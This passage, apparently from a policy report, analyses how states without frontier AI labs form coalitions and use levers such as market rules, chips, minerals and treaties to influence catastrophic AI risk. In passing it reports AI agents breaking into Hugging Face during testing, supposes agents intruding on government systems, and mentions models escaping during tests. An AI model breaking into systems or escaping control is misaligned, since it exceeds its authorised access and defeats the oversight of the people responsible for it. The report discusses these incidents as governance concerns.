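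The full lists also show little overlap. Twenty countries signed the Call for Control and 37 had joined WAICO, but only Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa did both. Two lists of those lengths drawn at random from the UN's 193 members would share about four names. This comparison is crude because many small states sign or join very little, so the expected overlap among active states is larger. Governments therefore probably avoid joining both groups to some extent.

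None of WAICO's 37 members belongs to the European Union, NATO or the G7, and Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba have all joined. Nine WAICO members form a fairly solid bloc. They also belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security grouping led by China and Russia, and their leaders together adopted a declaration on AI cooperation, published in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India belongs to the Shanghai grouping but not to WAICO, and the declaration does not list its leader.

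The six Nordic and Baltic countries that signed the Call for Control also form its core, but they differed over the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, on which Estonia and Latvia abstained.

The great powers sometimes take the same side on weapons. In the 2025 talks in Geneva, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. That could leave systems built to damage equipment outside any agreement. The United States and China lead rival groups on civilian AI, but on this point both opposed middle powers that wanted broad rules.

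### Kenya, Singapore and Brazil

Kenya is the only one of the twenty states with a yes in all four columns, and it also takes part in groups that the table doesn't cover. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), France involved Kenya, Brazil, Egypt, India and South Korea in the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026. Kenya also belongs to the international network of public institutes that test AI models. The signatories of the Paris Call in November recognised this network as a way to make evaluation results more comparable and accessible across regions, according to the text posted by the Prime Minister of Canada.

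Kenya's record since 2023 suggests that money and training are not its only reasons for joining AI initiatives. It signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts on severe harm, which offered poor countries almost nothing. Its interest in Chinese training courses is compatible with having other motives.

Singapore made the same choices as Kenya, except that it did not become a founding member of WAICO. WAICO mainly offers places on training courses, which a rich country has little use for. Singapore's influence comes mainly from its technical work and from being acceptable to both sides, and a founding seat in the Shanghai-based organization might have made it less acceptable to one of them. Its government has given no public reason that would settle why it stayed out. Singapore does sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a body of roughly 44 members that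 brings together heads of state and government, UN officials, and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Brazil joined WAICO and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but signed neither the Seoul statement nor the Call. Its government still worries about AI, as President Lula's demand for regulation and Brazil's push for a weapons treaty show.

Brazil's usual explanation, that the General Assembly should settle such questions, doesn't quite work either, because WAICO and the Call are both outside the General Assembly. WAICO offers industrial cooperation, and Brazil could join as a founder with a vote in its council, whereas signing the Call meant endorsing a text that Finland and Norway had launched.

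### What states gain by joining several groups

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in joining groups that are supposed to be rivals. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It signed the WAICO agreement in July, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the Call in September. He is also on the AI for Good commission.

In Shanghai, Tokayev said WAICO had the potential to become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later he asked UN members to explore creating a different international AI institution. Kazakhstan is landlocked between Russia and China, and each membership gives it some protection against depending on the others. Keeping them all is easy for now, because the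 Pax Silica declaration and the Call are non-binding and WAICO has hardly begun work. It would become harder if Washington made chip exports conditional on keeping Chinese systems out, or if WAICO adopted standards that American products did not meet.

The United Arab Emirates has been more selective. It sponsored both of the 2024 General Assembly resolutions, signed the Call and will host the 2028 AI summit, which gives it some control over the summit's agenda. It did not join WAICO, although it belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies in which China is the biggest. The most likely reason is that its data centres rely heavily on American chips, though the government has not said so.

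Türkiye joined neither WAICO nor the New Delhi list. It signed the Call, which does not hurt its own industry because the Call concerns frontier models that Türkiye does not build. It abstained on autonomous weapons, where its companies have a great deal to lose. Almost any state without a frontier lab could sign the Call without hurting its industry, which is one reason a signature is weaker evidence of a state's priorities than a vote on weapons by a country that sells them.

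South Africa signed the Call and joined WAICO but is not on the Seoul or New Delhi lists. This fits its foreign minister's demand for a stake in shaping the rules. WAICO membership gives it a place on a decision-making council, and signing the Call gives it grounds to ask for a role in designing any institution that follows. Taking part mostly requires staff time, which is scarce in a foreign ministry that also covers the African Union, BRICS, the Group of 77 and the UN.

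### WAICO and its stated aims

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries signed over two days at the end of July. Members will run it through a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out.

The signatories want AI to develop in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC lists three work priorities: capacity-building, matching countries that need AI tools with suppliers, and supporting UN programmes. RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds technical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), including harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.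 None of these accounts mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control. The word "safe" appears next to "ethical" and "trustworthy", as it did in the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions.

The work on standards is relevant to severe risk because a standards body could in principle set safety tests as well as file formats, and Chinese developers would find it hard to ignore tests that their own government had promoted. The published priorities don't suggest that such tests are planned. SESEC worries instead that, because most members have limited technical capacity, an organisation open to every state might in practice spread standards written in China.

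The older Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia chair at the UN, is looser, and attending its meetings does not commit a government to anything. More than 80 other countries, including the United States, Britain and France, sent representatives to its first meeting in December 2024, as China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reported. A meeting in May 2026 drew people from over 50 countries and international organisations, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

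### The Group of 77, BRICS and the African Union

The three older blocs formed for other purposes and took up AI later.

The Group of 77 is the bloc of 134 developing countries that pressed for more government influence over the UN's scientific panel. At its Havana summit in September 2023, the group's leaders rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. The group speaks through agreed texts, so a warning about frontier AI would have to be acceptable to both Cuba and Singapore, while a sentence about the digital divide is uncontroversial. Five of its members (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) signed the Call individually. A bloc's silence on loss of control is therefore weak evidence of what each member would sign alone.

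At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance that called for a central role for the UN, respect for each state's sovereignty and wider access to the technology. In the summit's main declaration, they asked for governance that would mitigate potential risks and meet the needs of all countries, which is close to the wording of resolution 78/311. A year later, seven of the ten states that were members in 2025 joined WAICO, while India, Egypt and the Emirates did not.

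The African Union's continental AI strategy, adopted in 2024, treats AI mainly as a means of development, and its concerns about harm centre on problems such as bias, lost jobs and disinformation. African governments are most united behind the least demanding initiatives. Most of them sponsored resolution 78/311, thirteen joined WAICO and two signed the Call. Mozambique, which had raised the idea of a treaty on existential risk in 2023, joined WAICO but did not sign the Call.

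All these groups demand access, so a government that wants it can join nearly any of them without changing what it says. The UN's consultations show that many governments share this demand. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, only the United States pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and China sided closely with developing countries.

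### Why Latin America has not formed a bloc

Latin American and Caribbean governments took a common position on autonomous weapons in 2023 but have none on frontier AI. In the summer of 2026, Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela joined WAICO, while Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica.

For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts about the region. Unlike the African Union, the region has no AI framework, which they attribute to political uncertainty, fragmented institutions, a lack of resources and dependence on foreign technology companies. They think binding regional agreements are unlikely in the short term and recommend starting with non-binding rules, shared statements about the risks and regional meetings that include scientists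 and civil society.

The lack of a framework probably matters less than the other causes. Latin American states agreed on autonomous weapons without one, and the African Union's strategy has not produced a common African position on frontier models. Dependence on foreign companies explains more. Hardly any Latin American government makes autonomous weapons, so asking for a treaty on them put no investment at risk. Rules on AI do put investment at risk, and President Milei is trying to attract the same companies that President Lula wants to regulate.

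Ebner and colleagues found that experts considered cooperation most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risks, because none of these requires governments to share sensitive details. Brazil and Argentina could both accept an incident-reporting scheme that left out such details, and it would be the most useful of the three in a case like the breach of Hugging Face.

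### How firm are the groups?

WAICO has the strongest legal form, because its members signed an international agreement and will have a permanent headquarters, but it is still mostly a plan. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports, from a foreign ministry briefing, that by November China had taken the lead in ratifying the agreement and counted 38 founding members. Many members also joined at a modest diplomatic level. Of the eight that joined at the end of July, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six signed through their ambassadors or, in Vietnam's case, a chargé d'affaires, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Signing at this level is normal for such agreements, but it is less of a political commitment than a president's signature.

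By contrast, most signatories of the Call for Control are presidents or prime ministers, but it has no budget, staff or scheduled meeting. If Stubb and Støre leave office, nobody is responsible for continuing it, though Norway has promised to follow up in the Nordic and Baltic group.

The coalitions are easier to tell apart by the money they offer than by their signatories. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reported that China announced 5,000 specialised AI training places for developing countries at the Shanghai conference where WAICO was launched. The US State Department expects to make three awards linked to Pax Silica, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot that tracks shipments through Panama's ports. Neither offer would bring a country near the AI frontier, but both are more than the Call's signatories have offered to the poorer states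 whose support they wanted.

Trained staff may be the best measure of a coalition. The network of testing institutes has no treaty and a low political profile, but its members employ people who examine frontier models and compare their methods. Kenya belongs to both that network and WAICO. If its officials learn to test models in the network and bring those tests to WAICO's council, an African government with no lab of its own could raise loss of control in a body that has so far left it out.

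## What can these states do if the United States and China do not join?

President Trump has ruled out American participation in broad terms. On 22 September 2026 he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and likened warnings that AI will kill everyone to warnings about global warming (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Less than an hour earlier, Guterres had asked the countries leading in AI to share information about new safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them (Xinhua 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). Trump repeated his refusal in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

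China has been more open to global AI rules than the United States. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July. By 2024 China had also backed a UN-led process to set up an international AI institution, according to *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). But supporting a process is much easier than accepting a limit on Chinese developers. China might join a treaty that the United States refuses, but it would probably not accept a cap that American labs could ignore.

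### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments cooperate on AI incidents but have not included anyone else. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. According to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Within a week both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

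The United States and China agreed to an incident channel, but the White House did not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the emergency system as something Washington would propose, so the channel probably existed mainly on paper. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Bessent instead stressed to CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

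The channel could carry a warning if a Chinese AI agent broke into an American system, but neither announcement would oblige either government to warn Kenya if one of their agents broke into a Kenyan ministry. Kenya could ask the United States and China separately for the same notification, which would need no treaty or global body. George Chen, a consultant whom Sedensky quotes, thinks other countries may follow the precedent. The American government may resist even such requests, since Michael Kratsios repeated his warning about global governance when the two countries announced their dialogue.

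Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators believe Washington wanted an AI summit because China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South. On this view, states without labs helped bring about the talks. This explanation flatters Beijing, and Washington had other reasons to talk.

### Conditions on market access

A government can regulate the AI models sold in its market even if the labs that make them are based elsewhere. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations normally have to evaluate the models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can examine a model, restrict its sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine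 the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Other countries could increase the pressure on labs by adopting the same tests or recognising the EU's results. A lab would then have one set of requirements to meet, and would risk losing more customers if it did not meet them. Kenya or Chile could join such an arrangement without building its own evaluation agency.

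This tool has three main limits. First, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and it is unclear how far the exemption covers a case like that. A lab could also keep its most capable model for internal use and sell only weaker ones.

A company can also leave the market. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Europeans lost access, while Meta went on developing the models.

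The American government can respond too. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports over other countries' digital taxes and rules. The government can also cut off access to a model before EU regulators find a problem with it, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026.

### Chips and the machines that make them

A few countries without frontier labs supply things that every leading lab needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for that process. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. TSMC, which manufactures most of the processors, is based in Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN.

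The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants to halt work on superintelligence. Its Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could make a halt effective even if some countries did not join. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would control only part of these resources, because American companies design most AI chips and run most of the large cloud services.

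Withholding memory would have the quickest effect, because new AI processors can't ship without it. Withholding lithography machines would limit growth in chip production over several years, since factories would keep using the machines they have. Neither step would affect the chips already in data centres, which the labs could use to train more models.

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, but under American pressure and against China. Applying the same controls to the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source built in San Diego, which gives Washington some legal control over their export. Japan and South Korea also host American troops. Restrictions on China encourage it to make its own supplies. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to build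 its own.

These countries may have more influence as partners than as opponents. Any serious limit on training would require governments to know where advanced chips are, and they would need Dutch, Japanese and South Korean records and cooperation to find out. The three governments could offer this help in return for a say in the limits.

### Critical minerals

China has shown that mineral exports can be a bargaining tool with Washington. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to return shipments to "appropriate levels" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

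The Democratic Republic of the Congo might be able to do the same with its cobalt, though when it restricted supply in 2025, its aim was to raise the price. It suspended exports that February and replaced the ban with quotas in October. South Africa mines most of the world's platinum and ruthenium, a metal used in hard disks.

China's power over rare earths comes largely from refining them, but Congo sends most of its cobalt to China for processing. Chinese companies also own several of Congo's largest mines, so an embargo meant for American labs would hit Chinese refineries first. Chips need very little cobalt compared with batteries. In December 2025, when rebels held major cities in its east and it wanted American help, Congo signed a partnership with the United States that covers minerals.

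Congo and South Africa could still use their minerals to bargain for local refineries, data centres or training, and their leaders raised minerals at the General Assembly with similar aims. But a cobalt quota seems unlikely to make OpenAI test a model more carefully.

### Building a shared model: the bridge powers proposal

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls these countries "AI bridge powers". They have researchers, data and computing power, but none has enough to stay at the frontier alone. The memo argues that without a joint project, each must either depend on foreign systems or use them less and be weaker as a result.

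The EU has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The EU plans five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips, by 2027.

The memo also projects what the leading developers will spend, extending past growth rates.

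| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford any figure in the table. But these are the costs of one run and one cluster, and a leading lab pays for several of each, along with many failed experiments. The projections may also be too low. The memo advises caution about them and notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

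The memo reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California counts towards the 87, so the figure measures how many people the project could try to recruit, not how many would join.

*Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 paper by two contributors to the memo, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reported progress on one obstacle. Distributed training now lets data centres in different countries work on the same model, so Europe could pool chips and electricity across borders. But nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. Europe also has only about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power, and on current plans a large gap will remain through 2030.

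A more awkward weakness is that the project would in practice need American-produced chips to have enough computing power, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. A project meant to protect its members from an American cut-off would therefore begin by buying from American companies, and the US government could stop the sale.

### Would another developer add to the race?

Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because catching up with the United States looks very hard. People who worry about loss of control fear instead that such a project might succeed. The leading labs would then have one more competitor to cite as a reason for not slowing down, and there would be another set of models that could escape during testing or be stolen.

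Abecassis and colleagues reply that a public partnership would not have to pursue short-term profit. It could compete for researchers by offering responsible work, which might push private labs to do the same. It would also give its members more weight in negotiations. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that safety depends on decisions made during training and testing, which countries that only buy models cannot influence. They concede that a partnership would not be "safety-leaning by default".

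However, the memo calls for the partnership to reach and keep up with the frontier, or even overtake it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that careful developers gain an advantage when the penalty for breaking safety rules exceeds the cost of following them. No such penalty applies to the leading labs worldwide today, so a careful newcomer would tend to fall behind, and its members would face pressure to relax their standards.

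Members could reduce the danger by writing a stopping point and outside inspection into the founding agreement before they spend billions. They could also aim to stay a year or so behind the leaders. That would give them reliable access and people who know how to test large models, while adding little to the race. However, they would lose much of the bargaining power the memo promises.

### What happened to treaties without the great powers

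The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule has slowed the talks on autonomous weapons, produced only modest limits on landmines in 1996. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in about a year's time, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan stayed out.

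The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon has almost stopped. Recorded casualties more than halved between 1999 and 2013. Even the United States hardly used such mines after 1991, but it had stopped exporting them before the treaty, so the treaty can't be the only cause of these changes.

Later wars reversed part of this. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The great powers had never joined the ban, and Finland left it some months before its president launched the appeal on frontier AI. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

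In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it took effect in 2021. More than 70 states have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. Some banks and pension funds have cited the treaty when refusing to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, and its members have promised to help victims of nuclear tests. No nuclear power has dismantled a warhead because of it, and China's arsenal has grown considerably since 2017.

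The mine ban changed more than the nuclear ban because many of its members had mines to destroy or fields to clear, and most armies could manage without the weapon. Members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up when they joined, though South Africa had once built six and dismantled them around 1990. A frontier AI treaty among states without labs would look more like the nuclear ban. But AI companies, unlike nuclear arsenals, depend on foreign customers, so members could refuse to buy from a company that broke the rules.

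### Three designs for an AI treaty

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention, in which states first agree on objectives and then negotiate separate protocols. Climate diplomacy began the same way. One protocol would share AI's benefits and another would cover catastrophic risks, sorting systems into four levels:

- systems with negligible global risk, which would need no international rules;
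- systems with manageable risk, which would need a licence that meets common standards;
- systems with tolerable risk, which only a joint international lab could develop;
- systems with unacceptable risk, which nobody could develop until adequate safety measures existed.

A core group of states could adopt the safety protocol first, though the protocol would eventually have to apply everywhere. The design gives middle powers no special role, but they could form the core group. The convention could also create the international institution that the Call for Control's signatories want to explore. Covering benefits and risks together might attract governments such as Nigeria's, which accepts limits on emissions in return for finance. Without the United States and China, however, the two strictest levels would cover hardly any company able to build such systems. The licences could still affect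 foreign labs if members required them for systems sold in their countries.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter and starts with the United States and China. They would lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Some AI research would become illegal.

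The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. Scher and colleagues expect that it might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which would fit the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries would mostly be asked to join and comply. Joining would also restrict a country's own AI development, because the limit is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that limit, so South Korea's plan to compete with leading Chinese open models would almost certainly have to stop.

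Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years. That developer could be a bridge powers project, so middle powers that built one would have to be ready to stop it.

A third design is a treaty against superintelligence that middle powers would sign without waiting for the great powers. It would take effect once its members have at least a fifth of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and India together would probably just pass both thresholds. Members would restrict AI hardware exports to non-members and AI service imports from them. Countries that continued banned research would face sanctions and then a full embargo. As membership grew, the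 great powers would lose more by staying out.

A large enough coalition is easier to add up on paper than to form, since India's government wants every nation to have its own models. The United States could also offer individual members better terms for leaving. The treaty's designers suggest heavy penalties for defectors, but these would make governments slower to sign. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence against dangerous research. But a threat by middle powers to attack an American data centre would not be believable, and it would drive away most of the governments the treaty needs.

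### Which tools bear on catastrophic risk?

A tool is relevant to catastrophic risk if it can change how labs train, test or secure their most capable models. Better access may be valuable, but it does not change these practices.

| Tool | Effect on catastrophic risk | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Market conditions | Real for models on sale, weak for models that labs keep internal | May reduce it if companies withdraw |
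| Chip supply chains | Potentially large, but the cost of using them against Washington is very high | Can help the countries that have them |
| Critical minerals | Almost none | Useful for winning investment and training |
| Shared frontier model | Could go either way, depending on binding rules for stopping | Large for members |
| Treaty without the great powers | Small unless members attach trade conditions | Depends on funding |
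| Incident notification | Limits damage but does little to prevent it | None |

Conditions on market access are the best tool available now, because the EU already has the legal powers to set them and other governments can adopt similar powers one at a time. These conditions would work better if they covered the whole company, including its internal testing, and not just the product it wants to sell.

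None of these tools would stop a lab that had its government's full support and was willing to lose foreign customers. But American policy on AI at the UN reversed after one election, and a serious accident could reverse it again. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should have measures ready before leaders decide to act. States without labs can draft the treaty text, develop the tests and train the inspectors without anyone's permission.
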